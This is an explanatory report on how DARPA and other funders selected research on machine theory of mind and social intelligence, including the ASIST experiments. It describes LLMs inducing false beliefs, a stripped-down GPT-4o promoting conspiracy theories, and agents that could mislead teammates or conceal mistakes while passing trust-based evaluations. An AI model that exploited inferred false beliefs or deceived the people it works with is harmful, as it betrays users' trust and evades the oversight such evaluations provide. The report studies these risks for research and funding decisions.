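# How funders have chosen which machine social-intelligence research to support, 2018–2026

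## Why social skill in machines can help or harm, and how a funder could take account of it

Machine social intelligence is the ability of an AI system to infer the beliefs, goals and intentions of people or other machines, and to act on what it infers. A tutoring program that works out which step a pupil has misunderstood has a little of this ability, as does a bargaining program that guesses how low a seller will go. Much of the recent research concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, which companies already offer for therapy, companionship and teaching, as Street noted in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024). Since 2018, funding has come from DARPA (the US military's research agency), public science agencies, the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity), and philanthropies that fund AI alignment (work to make AI systems act in line with human values).

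Theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and predict their behaviour from these, is central to social skill. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) traces the term to a 1978 paper by Premack and Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Children are usually tested for it with a false-belief test, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is "the basket", which requires understanding that Sally wrongly believes the marble is still there. A child who answers "the box" is giving the marble's actual location.

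Language models can pass tests of this kind, but a single pass is weak evidence of social skill. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the classic stories and their answers are all over the internet, so a model has very likely seen them in training. Nguyen's survey found that models match people on some tasks but that their skill remains limited and fragile.

### One skill, two uses

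Suppose a woman asks her phone's assistant to book a taxi to the airport for half past five because she believes a friend's plane lands at six. The assistant has airline data showing that it will land at nine. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) uses a late flight as an example of helpful social skill, in which the assistant gives the user a true belief by showing them the current data. But the same assistant could book the taxi, keep quiet about the delay, and offer her a table at an airport restaurant that pays it a commission.

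The two assistants do the same work up to the last step. Each has to establish when the plane lands, infer that the woman thinks otherwise, and predict that she will set out too early because of it. Then one corrects her belief and the other takes advantage of it. *AVCORP* (2026) is a collection of annotated dialogues for research on deception. Its definition of deception arguably covers the silent assistant too: an agent deceives when it intentionally leads a target to form *or keep* a belief that the agent takes to be false, in order to advance its own goal. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that deception depends on theory of mind, because a deceiver has to plan around another's wrong belief and so has to understand that others can hold wrong beliefs.

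Theory of mind is a dual-use capability because it can serve cooperation but also deception, manipulation or coercion. A cooperative capability, by contrast, raises the welfare of all parties across a wide range of situations. Whether a social skill is dual-use or cooperative depends partly on where the system uses it. In a common-goal setting, such as a rescue team, all agents want the same outcome and nobody gains by misleading a teammate. In a mixed-motive setting, such as a sale, interests only partly align, and a seller who understands the buyer better can use that understanding to find a fair price or to extract an unfair one.

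Slater and colleagues tested both uses by giving six LLMs a list of beliefs to induce in the characters of a small simulated world. The models acted by moving people and objects between rooms. For instance, to make Olivia believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is at reception, a model can send Olivia and the laptop to the break room, then Olivia to the cafeteria, and then the laptop to reception. The models did better at inducing true beliefs than false ones, which the researchers call a positive signal for alignment. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on a false-belief task were about a sixth of those on a true-belief task.

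Inducing a false belief takes more care than inducing a true one, because the planner has to control what a character does not see as well as what it sees. Greater skill seems to reduce that difficulty. GPT-5 (August 2025), the most capable model in the study, succeeded on about 80% of the false-belief tasks, against about 55% for the 40 human participants, and the gap between its success rates for true and false beliefs was much smaller than the other models'. A funder therefore cannot count on helpful uses staying ahead of harmful ones by themselves.

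The experiment also shows why the definition of machine social intelligence includes acting. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly answered the questions about characters' beliefs in 222 of 440 false-belief tasks in which it then failed to bring those beliefs about. Funding better inference is therefore different from funding better use of it. Neither gives a system a propensity or prevents one, since a propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. Slater and colleagues say that their tasks, which set goals without motives, give no evidence of when a model would choose to deceive.

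### How funding decisions are made, and what the documents show

A funder's decision usually passes through four stages: a solicitation, which is the public document stating what the funder will pay for and how it will judge proposals; a review against those criteria; an award; and reports on what the money produced. The process at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) is well documented. NSF says its program officers typically find at least three outside experts for each proposal. The experts judge it by two standing criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts (the project's potential effect on society), plus any that the solicitation adds. The program officer then recommends an award or a refusal to a division director, according to NSF's *Merit Review Process*.

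The solicitation is the best evidence of what a funder wanted, because the funder wrote it before seeing any proposal, but it is weaker evidence of what the funder did not want. If a call for better inference of teammates' beliefs doesn't mention deception, the funder made no public request on the subject, but an official may still have raised it in a meeting.

Review criteria show what a funder told its experts to look for, but seldom how much each consideration counted. NSF uses reviewers' judgements "along with other factors", including the balance of the whole portfolio. The National Science Board (2026), which oversees the agency, considers this discretion a strength and wants program directors to be empowered in making decisions and building portfolios. The reasons for a particular choice may therefore be in a memo. According to NSF, applicants receive the reviews, with the reviewers'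 identities removed, and a description of the context of the decision. The public has no right to either.

An award shows which project won and usually the amount, but not which proposals were rejected. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the funder turned down a more dangerous project or never received such a proposal.

Reports and papers come last and show what the researchers thought after doing the work. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), a study of LLMs in bargaining games, warns that models with advanced theory of mind could manipulate people's purchases and exploit their emotional weaknesses. The paper names its funder, the National Medical Research Council of Singapore's Ministry of Health, but states that the opinions in it are the researchers' own and not the council's, so the warning is not evidence that the council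 weighed the danger when it made the grant.

### Five tests

An outsider can put the same five questions to any funder's documents:

- Relative effect: does the funder prefer research that it expects to help beneficial uses more than harmful ones?
- Neglectedness: does it ask how unlikely it is that the work would be done soon without its money?
- Harm screen: does a reviewer ask whether the project could have harmful consequences, and whether the applicants are managing them?
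- Limits on recipients: does the funder restrict who receives the resulting code, data or trained system?
- Limits on publication: can the funder or the researchers hold back part of the findings?

Strictly, an asymmetry criterion is a funding rule that favours research expected to help beneficial uses more than harmful ones, so only a rule about relative effect qualifies. The other rules may favour such research in particular cases, and how each does so matters.

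A funder that chose research only for its neglectedness would pay as readily for an unexplored way of manipulating people as for an unexplored way of explaining things to them. Neglectedness matters because it affects how much a grant can achieve toward the funder's other goals. In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on attempts to steer technology, Sandberg adds that the first investigations in a new area often yield the most knowledge, so money tends to go further in understudied fields.

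A harm screen either passes or fails a project, so it removes the worst projects but doesn't help a funder choose between a mostly helpful one and one that barely passed. Refusing to fund a project may also move the work elsewhere. Sandberg's example is the Dickey–Wicker amendment of 1996, which barred US federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Private funders kept supporting the research, and several US states funded it themselves to keep researchers from leaving.

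Limiting who receives a result favours helpful uses if the funder can tell good users from bad ones and the result does not leak. Sandberg contrasts nuclear weapons with encryption software. Governments could not keep the basic secrets of nuclear weapons, but they could control materials and key components. When the US government tried to keep encryption software from spreading in the 1990s, its export controls largely failed because code was easy to copy and move. Findings about how to infer a person's beliefs spread in the same way. A developer that keeps a trained model on its own servers has more control because it can choose its customers.

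Limits on publishing a method keep it from people who would misuse it, but also from people who would build defences against it. Sandberg reports that secrecy orders on US patents kept inventions out of the public domain and reduced later invention even after officials lifted them. It also matters who judges the risk. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) rates the risk of its own publication as low because it reviews deceptive behaviour that others had already reported. That is reasonable for a review, but the people who made the judgement wanted to publish.

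### A worked example

The three proposals below and their numbers are invented. Each would add some points of cooperative skill and some of exploitative skill to AI systems, and each has some chance of going ahead without the funder. The last column is the difference between the two kinds of skill, multiplied by the chance that the work would not happen without the funder.

| Proposal | Cooperative skill | Exploitative skill | Difference | Chance it happens anyway | Difference that would not otherwise occur |
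|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 25 | 5 | 90% | 0.5 |
| B | 12 | 1 | 11 | 20% | 8.8 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 16 | 90% | 1.6 |

A funder that wants the largest benefit picks A. One that wants the most benefit after subtracting harm picks C, which scores 16 points, against 11 for B and 5 for A. If the funder also considers what its own money would change, it picks B, because A and C would very probably go ahead without its money.

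Under one of the less direct rules, the funder uses a harm screen to reject any proposal that adds more than 10 exploitative points, then chooses among the rest by benefit alone. This removes A, and the funder picks C, as it would by comparing the two effects. Under another, the funder restricts A's results to vetted users. If that halved the exploitative gain to 12.5, the difference between A's two effects would rise to 17.5, and A would overtake C.

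B can also win if the funder ignores harm. If the score is just the cooperative points multiplied by the chance that the work would not otherwise happen, A scores 3, B 9.6 and C 2. An award to a project like B is therefore weak evidence that the funder cared about exploitation. Finding out requires checking the solicitation and the criteria.

The example assumes equal costs. It also assumes that the grant either causes the work or makes no difference, whereas real grants often bring work forward by a year or two. Letting one point of exploitative skill cancel one point of cooperative skill is a moral judgement. If a harmful point counted for less than about half a helpful one, A would beat C on the difference. If it counted for more than about two and two-thirds helpful ones, B would beat C even before adjusting for neglectedness. The estimate of what would happen anyway can be rougher, because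 B stays ahead of C in the last column even if B has an 85% chance of going ahead without the funder.

Above all, the example assumes that someone can measure the two effects. Mistakenly scoring C's exploitative skill as 9 instead of 4 would wipe out its lead over B in the plain difference. For finished systems, researchers have come close to measuring both effects on one scale. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM that argued either for it or against it. In the first of four experiments, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o from which they had removed nearly all safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The two effects did not differ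 significantly in size.

The balance changed with the design. When the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank to about 4.6 points while the fall stayed at about 11. In a later experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points even among people whose conversation was supposed to raise it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 largely complied. A funder could reasonably conclude that supporting work on safeguards can reduce the harm more than the benefit. But this kind of persuasion seems to work mainly by supplying many apparent facts, a skill related to theory of mind but distinct from it. Costello and colleagues also measured existing models, whereas a funder has to guess the size of the effects before there is anything to test.

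### Differential technology development

The general idea behind this kind of comparison is differential technology development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in a 2002 paper on risks of human extinction and developed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) set it out as a principle for governments, research funders and companies, which should influence the order in which technologies arrive so that some reduce the risks of others. This means delaying technologies that raise risk and speeding up those that lower it. A risk-lowering technology may make a dangerous one safer, defend against it, or replace it with a less risky one that does the same job. Low-emission energy is the standard example of a substitute, and Sandberg notes that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with every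 doubling of the total shipped. The broader term, differential progress, means advancing beneficial capabilities faster than harmful or dual-use ones, and the Cooperative AI Foundation has its own version for cooperative skill.

The principle appeals to funders for a practical reason: it does not require everyone to agree. One willing funder can start a protective project even if the others misjudge it, whereas stopping a dangerous line of research requires every possible backer to hold off.

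The main doubt is that nobody can reliably say, before the research is done, which technologies will help and which will harm. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. Such cases illustrate the Collingridge dilemma, that people are rarely aware of a technology when they could do most to shape it. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), a peer-reviewed successor to the 2022 paper, keeps the argument under a new name and claims only that foreseeing effects and changing the order in which technologies arrive are both "sometimes viable".

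Sandberg thinks that foresight works best when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, when progress comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly. Social skill in machines meets the first condition, since a system that can track and change beliefs can obviously deceive. But nobody can confidently foresee how large the harmful effect will be relative to the helpful one, which the relative-effect test requires. Sandberg also expects the principle to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose good and bad effects are mixed and hard to predict, and theory of mind looks like one.

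Even defensive work is hard to classify as helpful or harmful. *AVCORP* is meant to help people and machines recognise deception, which makes it a natural candidate for preferential funding. But to catch a deceiver, an investigator has to model how the deceiver is modelling the investigator, so both sides escalate. Better defence requires more theory of mind, which deceivers can also use.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) uses an economic model to suggest a partial solution to the problem of prediction. If society scales up a new technology slowly, it learns about the harms as they appear and gains time to prepare for them, so it need not know everything in advance. A research funder controls a grant but has little say over how widely others use the result. The closest it could come to this approach is to pay in stages, measure the helpful and harmful effects after each one, and make the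 next payment depend on the difference.

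## DARPA's choice of social-intelligence research, 2018–2019

In March 2019 DARPA invited proposals for machines that could understand their human teammates. It planned to fund the work in three stages and test the machines twice in each. Every measure it proposed concerned how well the machines understood and helped their team, though a funder worried about dual-use research might also have used staged funding and repeated tests. In 2018 DARPA had launched a program called Machine Common Sense, part of which dealt with the simpler social skill of recognising, as a baby does, that somebody is trying to get something.

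### The problem as DARPA stated it

In its solicitation *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* (2019), DARPA said that AI had made little progress in understanding people, the most important part of its environment, and that this was holding back safe and productive teams of humans and machines. A program that follows orders perfectly can still be a poor teammate. For example, it might warn a medic about a blocked corridor she has just walked past but not about one she hasn't seen.

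DARPA therefore asked for agents (programs that observe their surroundings and act on their own) with two skills. The first was theory of mind. Agents had to infer a partner's goals and "situational knowledge", which DARPA defined as what a person believes about the current situation, correctly or not. This includes false beliefs like Sally's about her marble. The second was helping to maintain shared mental models, the overlapping understanding of the task, the equipment and one another that members of a good team develop. The agent would then predict what its partners needed and offer it at a useful moment.

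Joshua Elliott, the DARPA official who ran the program, used a puzzle about food trucks to explain the first skill to prospective applicants. His slides for that meeting, *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* (Elliott, 2019), describe three trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, that share two parking spaces. The task is to work out which truck a man likes best. He leaves his office, walks past the Korean truck to see what is in the second space, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. He was probably hoping for the Mexican truck, which did not come that day.

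Bayesian theory of mind, one of the existing methods that Elliott discussed, does this reasoning by calculating how likely the man's behaviour would be under each possible favourite. The numbers in this example are invented. A lover of Korean food might walk past the Korean truck 5% of the time and then come back 95% of the time, which gives 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. A lover of Lebanese food might walk on 90% of the time but turn down the Lebanese truck only 5% of the time, which also gives about 0.05. A lover of Mexican food might walk on 90% of the time and then choose between the two trucks at random, which gives 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. If the three favourites were equally likely beforehand, the chance that he wanted Mexican food is 0.45 divided by the total of 0.54, or about 83%.

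Elliott objected that reasoning with this method is slow and that researchers have to build its model of the street by hand. Neural networks that learn their own model adapted better, but researchers had demonstrated them only in simple two-dimensional grids. Rule-based systems coped with complicated settings but failed easily. Elliott wanted ASIST's agents to handle settings that were both complicated and changing, while observing real people through noisy data and stepping in to help them.

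### Three technical areas and six evaluations

DARPA divided the work into three technical areas. Teams in the first would build the agents, and DARPA expected to fund four to six of them. It wanted agents that could infer and predict in real time, cope with sudden changes, and profile each teammate's expertise, limitations, effective roles and common behaviours. To supplement data from the test environment, builders could propose non-invasive sensors to track a person's physical state and software to monitor the person's input devices.

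DARPA expected to make many smaller awards in the second area, where researchers would develop theories of how people work with each other and with machines. They had to pre-register their hypotheses by recording them before the experiment, including the direction and rough size of the effect they expected. Pre-registration stops researchers from presenting what they find in the data as something they had predicted. DARPA also said it would evaluate these teams on the theories they had invalidated as well as those they had validated.

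DARPA would choose a single team for the third area to build the testbed, recruit the human participants, keep the register of hypotheses and run every confirmatory experiment. It barred this team from the other two areas so that nobody would evaluate their own work. DARPA gave a customised version of the video game Minecraft as an example of a suitable testbed.

The program was to last 48 months, with each phase adding to the social complexity.

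| Phase | Months | Human partners | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–15 | One | Month 9 | Month 15 |
| 2 | 16–30 | Several, in teams of up to 10 | Month 24 | Month 30 |
| 3 | 31–48 | Teams whose members have specialised roles | Month 39 | Month 47 |

The first evaluation in each phase would use fairly simple tasks and one kind of disruption, and the second would use harder tasks and three kinds. DARPA's examples of disruptions were a sudden change in the mission's goal, a change to the environment or the team, and a change of strategy. A rescue team might learn halfway through that it must look for a missing child first, or lose contact with its engineer. Each research team had to show that its technical approach was viable before it could continue to the next phase, but DARPA did not plan to eliminate a fixed number of teams.

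DARPA wanted the evaluations to measure the agent's social skill and the team's effectiveness. Its suggested measures included the accuracy and speed of the agent's inferences and predictions, the agent's usefulness, people's trust in it, and how long a team took to adapt to a disruption. The solicitation set no pass marks, but the program had some by July 2021, according to *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* by Elliott and Brian Sandberg, a technical adviser at DARPA (Elliott and Sandberg, 2021). More than 75% of users were to use the agent and say they trusted it in the second phase, and more than 95% in the third. Teams with an agent were to adapt to disruptions in 30% less time than human teams, and later in 60% less. The researchers were to test or publish more than 200 hypotheses by the end.

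### How DARPA judged proposals

DARPA listed three review criteria in descending order of importance:

1. Overall scientific and technical merit. The approach had to be innovative, feasible and complete, and applicants had to identify the main technical risks and explain how they would reduce them.
2. Potential contribution and relevance to the DARPA mission. DARPA described that mission as making early investments that "create or prevent strategic surprise" for US national security. Reviewers would also consider whether an applicant's claims to intellectual property would make it harder for the government to put the technology to use.
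3. Cost realism. The budget had to match the technical plan. This is a test of whether applicants understood the work, and a cheap proposal did not score higher for being cheap.

DARPA assessed each proposal against its criteria rather than against other proposals, because applicants were not all bidding to do the same specified job. It then chose among those that met the criteria according to technical quality, importance to its programs and the money available, so an acceptable proposal could still be rejected.

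A concern about exploitation could most easily have entered through the second criterion, which asked about a project's effect on national security, whereas NSF asked about its effect on society. Under DARPA's criterion, whether a machine's ability to mislead people was helpful or harmful would depend on who used it. A machine that could mislead an enemy commander might count as a contribution, but one that an enemy could use to mislead Americans would be a threat.

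### The five tests applied

None of these criteria favoured research that would help beneficial uses more than harmful ones. DARPA came closest in its choice of subject, since research on good teammates could plausibly advance cooperation more than manipulation. But the profiles of teammates are dual-use. A record that a medic overlooks side rooms when she is tired would help an agent remind her to check them, and would also help someone hide something from her.

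DARPA only partly tested whether research was neglected. It excluded research that would mainly produce gradual improvements, and it asked applicants to explain how their work differed from other projects. But a new idea can still be about to attract money from elsewhere. Only government bodies and federally funded research centres had to show that the private sector did not already offer the work, a rule meant to limit their competition with companies.

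None of the solicitation's protective rules screened proposals for misuse. Applicants who planned experiments on people had to submit their plans to an institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants, and then to a further official review. Other rules covered animals, conflicts of interest, export controls and sensitive defence information. DARPA asked every applicant "what are the risks?", but the review criteria show that it meant technical risks, such as a sensor that might not work.

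Human-subjects review could not have addressed what an army or a company might later do with a machine that reads people well. A review board would ask whether players in the testbed had consented and whether anybody could leak their eye-tracking data. The Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human participants, tells boards not to treat the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as risks of the study.

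The solicitation did not ask applicants to think about misuse or tell reviewers to assess it. DARPA may have considered misuse elsewhere. It kept its detailed rules on human subjects and contracts on separate pages, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, an overview written for Congress, has a section on how the agency integrates ethical, social and legal considerations.

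DARPA's rules on recipients mostly widened access. It strongly encouraged open-source licences and wanted the testbed and its data to be mature enough by the end of the programme to release openly to other researchers. Released code is hard to take back, as the attempt to control encryption software showed. Foreign organisations could take part if they complied with export controls and security rules. DARPA wanted at least the right to use the software for government purposes.

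DARPA also expected to place no limits on publishing fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily share. The exception was research likely to reveal the performance of military systems or manufacturing methods critical to defence, which researchers would need DARPA's permission to publish. A paper showing how an agent could take advantage of people who trust it too much would probably not have needed permission. Openness also lets outsiders check the experiments. But DARPA argued for open-source software as a way for researchers to build on one another's work, and did not weigh that benefit against the risk of misuse.

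### Why a shared goal hides exploitation

ASIST is a clear example of a common-goal setting. According to Elliott and Sandberg, the program's testbed was a rescue game in which a medic, an engineer and a searcher had 15 minutes to save as many victims as possible. An agent that misled the medic would usually do worse at its own goal, because the team would save fewer victims.

The rescue game cannot distinguish an agent that would never mislead a partner from one that would do so whenever it gained from it. Neither agent has anything to gain by misleading the human in this game, so both behave the same way. An examiner who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely will still think so after all six evaluations. As with the food trucks, behaviour that is equally likely under two explanations is no evidence for either. To tell the agents apart, the examiner would need a sale,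 a negotiation or some other situation where an agent could gain by misleading the human. The Cooperative AI Foundation later preferred such mixed-motive settings.

A rescue game could reveal deception by a well-meaning agent. The agent might exaggerate a threat to make a slow player hurry, or hide bad news to keep morale up, and the team might save more victims as a result. DARPA's suggested measures would have scored this as success. They covered whether the agent's beliefs about people were accurate, but not whether what it told them was true. Measuring trust has a similar weakness. An agent can win the trust of 95% of its users by being reliable or by concealing its mistakes, and it's hard to distinguish the two from a survey.

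The shared goal also applied only within the team. In 2021 Elliott and Sandberg listed possible military uses including search and rescue, planning, training, "information operations" and "force application". Information operations are attempts to influence or disrupt an adversary's decisions while protecting one's own. The list may mean only that an agent would coach the people who carry out such operations, which fits the program's emphasis on teamwork. Even so, team members may be cooperating fully with one another in order to deceive people outside the team.

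### The case for DARPA's choice

The best argument for ASIST is that machines understood little about people when DARPA designed it. In *Using AI to Build Better Human-Machine Teams* (2019), its announcement of the program, DARPA called AI's inability to model human partners "the single biggest challenge" to effective human-machine teaming. It gave no comparison with other obstacles, such as unreliable sensors, so the ranking is only an opinion, but the underlying claim was reasonable. If Elliott was right that the most adaptable methods worked only in simple grids, machines that misunderstood soldiers were already a problem, long before any machine was likely to manipulate them skilfully.

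Such misunderstandings can be fatal. Elliott and Sandberg described uses that included hostage rescue and medical care in the field, where a medic who wrongly believes that a colleague has treated a casualty may leave that person to die. In its 2019 case for the research, DARPA cited safety, efficiency and productivity, and did not rely on a count of such deaths. It also expected the research to improve the understanding of all-human teams.

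A shared goal also makes the results of a first experiment easier to interpret. If a person does badly in a negotiation with an agent, the agent may have misread the person or read them well and taken advantage, and you can't tell which from the result alone. When everyone wants to save the same victims, a better score is much more likely to mean that the agent gave better help. The shared goal, pre-registration, and having different groups build and evaluate the agents gave DARPA a good chance of learning whether its agents were useful.

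The objection is the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest for a funder to influence in its early years. DARPA could have responded to it without abandoning teamwork. The testing team already had to design evaluations in which the mission's goal suddenly changed. In just one of them, it could have given the agent a private goal that conflicted with its partner's and recorded what the agent told the partner. The result would have been weak evidence about how later systems would behave, but the program would have had a measure of exploitation from the beginning.

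### Machine Common Sense

DARPA's other investment in machine social intelligence was the Machine Common Sense program. The agency's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), the basic-research part of its budget request to Congress, explains that AI systems could recognise images and win at chess, but that people had to train or program them carefully for every situation. The program would instead model the core systems of human thought that develop early in life, including intuitive physics, a sense of place, and the understanding of "intentional agents", meaning beings that act for a purpose. A second strand would extract common-sense knowledge from the web.

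DARPA planned to evaluate the models in 2020 against known milestones in children's development. Two tests that came out of its program, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark and AGENT (both 2021), show how this works for recognising goals. A model watches short animations in which a simple figure repeatedly goes to one object rather than another, and then the objects change places. If the model has learned that the figure's goal is a particular object, it should register more surprise when the figure goes to the old location than when it follows the object to the new one. Psychologists test babies in much the same way, treating a longer look as a sign of surprise. This kind of test appeals to DARPA because a model cannot pass just by memorising the figure's path. It needs some understanding of the figure's goal, which it could also use in situations nobody has prepared it for.

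DARPA's reasons for the program were therefore generality and a human standard of comparison. The budget request does not include the criteria reviewers used to judge proposals, and its description of the program mentions neither misuse nor a preference for cooperative uses. The omission matters less than in ASIST, because noticing that somebody wants a ball is a much more limited ability than planning around their false beliefs, and the tests don't require the software being tested to act on anyone.

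Elsewhere in the same request, DARPA asked for $17.2 million for 2020, up from $6.1 million, to protect machine-learning systems against deceptive data. It also asked for $27.0 million for research on human social systems, partly to improve the military's ability to assess intent and deception. Both programs addressed deception by others, and neither description mentioned that a machine with social skills might deceive the people it worked with.

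### The awards and the budget

Three of the ASIST awards show how DARPA turned its plan into projects. Aptima, a company that studies how people and AI systems work together, won the testing role with Arizona State University and the Center for Open Science, which was a natural partner because the program was built on pre-registration. A University of Central Florida team led by Stephen Fiore won an award to study how teams think through problems together. The project's page, *DARPA ASIST*, describes a future in which soldiers and machines learn from each other. Charles River Analytics, another company, won a four-year project to build a coach for teams. According to *AI technology to improve team performance under DARPA's ASIST program* (Helfrich, 2020), the coach was to monitor each team member unobtrusively. Unobtrusive monitoring interrupts people less, but it also gives them less opportunity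 to object to what the coach infers about them.

ASIST's cost is harder to establish than Machine Common Sense's. In its budget request for fiscal year 2020, DARPA listed $13.5 million for Machine Common Sense in 2019 and requested $16.8 million for 2020, out of $220.8 million for mathematics and computer science. ASIST has no separate line in that part of the request, although Elliott and Sandberg labelled the program "6.1", the Pentagon's code for basic research. The ASIST solicitation gives no total either, and DARPA wrote in it that award sizes would depend on the quality of proposals and the funds available.

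ASIST's first-year money may have come from Human-Machine Symbiosis, a new line in DARPA's 2020 budget request. DARPA asked for $13.0 million under that line to help machines work with people as "colleagues, partners, and teammates". But it did not name ASIST there, and its plans for that year included agents that guide people through physical tasks and machines that seek out missing knowledge, which match ASIST only loosely, so the $13.0 million is not a figure for ASIST. The solicitation gives a rough idea of the program's size. It covered agent builders, theorists and a testing team, and DARPA told applicants to plan for meetings of 75 to 100 people.

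## What the ASIST experiments found, and what DARPA funded next

ASIST ran from autumn 2019 to summer 2024. By November 2021 it involved 320 people from 31 organisations, according to Freeman, Huang and colleagues' slides for *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (2021). Six teams of computer scientists built agents, and six teams of social scientists supplied theories and software for measuring teamwork. Aptima and its partners designed the experiments and ran the evaluations.

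Published reports cover four studies, all in customised versions of Minecraft. The agents only watched people play in Studies 1 and 2, but also gave advice in Studies 3 and 4.

| Study | Task | Players | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rescue victims alone, in three 10-minute missions | 57 individuals | Inferred what a player knew and predicted the next rescue |
| 2 | Rescue victims as a team, in two 15-minute missions | 64 teams of three | Inferred knowledge and false beliefs, predicted scores and movements |
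| 3 | Rescue victims as a team, in two 17-minute missions | Teams of three, 232 missions | Sent written advice |
| 4 | Dispose of bombs as a team, with 10 minutes in the field | 276 people in teams of three, 1,095 missions | Sent written advice with preset replies |

### Inferring what one player knew

Study 1, which Huang (2023) describes in *Establishing Human Observer Criterion in Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence Agents*, had 24 low-risk victims and ten high-risk victims. Each low-risk victim was worth 10 points and took 7.5 seconds to rescue. Each high-risk victim was worth 30 points and took 15 seconds, so rescuing them earned more points per second, but they died five minutes into the mission. A detector beeped once outside a room with only low-risk victims and twice outside a room with a high-risk victim.

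The experimenters explained both the beeps and the scoring to 19 players, only the scoring to another 19, and neither to the remaining 19. At three pauses and at the end of each mission, the agents had to identify which group a player belonged to, using the player's survey answers and a log of everything the player did. The explanations affected play, and the fully informed group averaged 398 points while the uninformed group averaged 342.

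For comparison, three graduate students made the same judgements from video. They chose the right group 61.7% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. Three of the agents scored 64%, 75% and 80%. The students correctly predicted which type of victim a player would rescue next 67% of the time, while the same three agents scored 70%, 76% and 96%.

DARPA's July 2021 slides describe the test of inferring a player's training as close to measuring "a true 'Theory of Mind'". That description is generous, partly because the students watched in real time without replays, whereas the agents received exact records of events. The research teams reported their own agents' accuracy, and the other three agents did not attempt comparable tasks. Some of the predictions were also easy. After five minutes only low-risk victims were left to rescue, so a program that tracked only the time would get those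 predictions right without modelling the player's mind.

Players' behaviour also did not always show what they knew. One uninformed player rescued only high-risk victims in the first five minutes, and a student concluded that this player knew the scoring. The player may just have noticed that those victims were about to die.

### Planting false beliefs in a team

In Study 2, Freeman and colleagues had three people play a searcher, a medic and an engineer in the same virtual building, talking over an audio link. A medic could treat a regular victim alone for 10 points, but all three players had to gather to wake a critical victim, who was worth 50. The experimenters gave each player a map with a different part of the building filled in.

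They also gave everyone numbered blocks to leave at doors as signals, with a key to the numbers. In two players' keys, 1 meant "no victim here" and 2 meant "regular victim here". The third player's key had these meanings swapped. If the searcher has the swapped key and the medic leaves a 1 outside an empty room, the searcher will think there is a victim inside and go in. Predicting this requires the same understanding as predicting that Sally will look in the basket.

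The agents had to predict a team's final score, identify which map and which key each player had, and predict whether a player would enter a room after misreading a block. Freeman and colleagues tested them on 24 missions kept out of the training data. Human observers answered the same questions from video.

The agents beat guessing in nearly all cases, but the human observers did better than every agent on all four measures. On an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect, the observers beat guessing by 0.47 on average and the agents by 0.35. The agents trailed the observers most on the two questions about false beliefs. The agents' judgements about the keys improved during a mission, as they saw more blocks, but their judgements about the maps did not reliably improve, perhaps because many players ignored their maps and so gave no clue to which one they had.

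Study 2's result deserves more weight than Study 1's, in which the machines did better, because all six agents answered the same questions on missions they had not seen, and the evaluation team did not enter an agent of its own. The result suggests that in 2021 such programs could detect a false belief in a live team, though less well than a human observer.

### How an agent worked out what a player believed

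The agent from SIFT, one of the six teams, shows how this kind of inference works. Freeman and colleagues give the outline of its method:

1. The agent observes what a player does.
2. It searches for plans that could explain the actions, using rules about how a goal breaks down into steps. A rescue, for instance, might consist of reaching a room, entering it and treating the victim.
3. It attaches beliefs to each explanation, such as "this player thinks a 1 means a victim".
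4. It weighs the explanations against one another and works out which beliefs are most likely.

The following numbers are invented. A searcher comes to a door where a teammate has left a block marked 1, and goes in. One player in three has the swapped key, so the agent starts with a one-third probability that the searcher has it. If so, going in makes sense, and the agent expects it 80% of the time. If the searcher has the ordinary key, the block means that the room is empty, and the agent expects the searcher to go in only 20% of the time, perhaps to double-check.

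The swapped-key explanation has a weight of 1/3 × 0.8, or about 0.27, and the ordinary-key explanation has a weight of 2/3 × 0.2, or about 0.13. Dividing 0.27 by the total of 0.40 gives a 67% probability that the searcher has the swapped key. If the searcher does the same at another door, the probability rises to 89%. The agent can then predict about a 73% chance that the searcher will enter the next room marked with a 1 (0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.2).

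An advisor could use this result to tell the searcher what the block was supposed to mean, but someone else could use it just as well to lure the searcher into a particular room by leaving a block marked 1 at the door.

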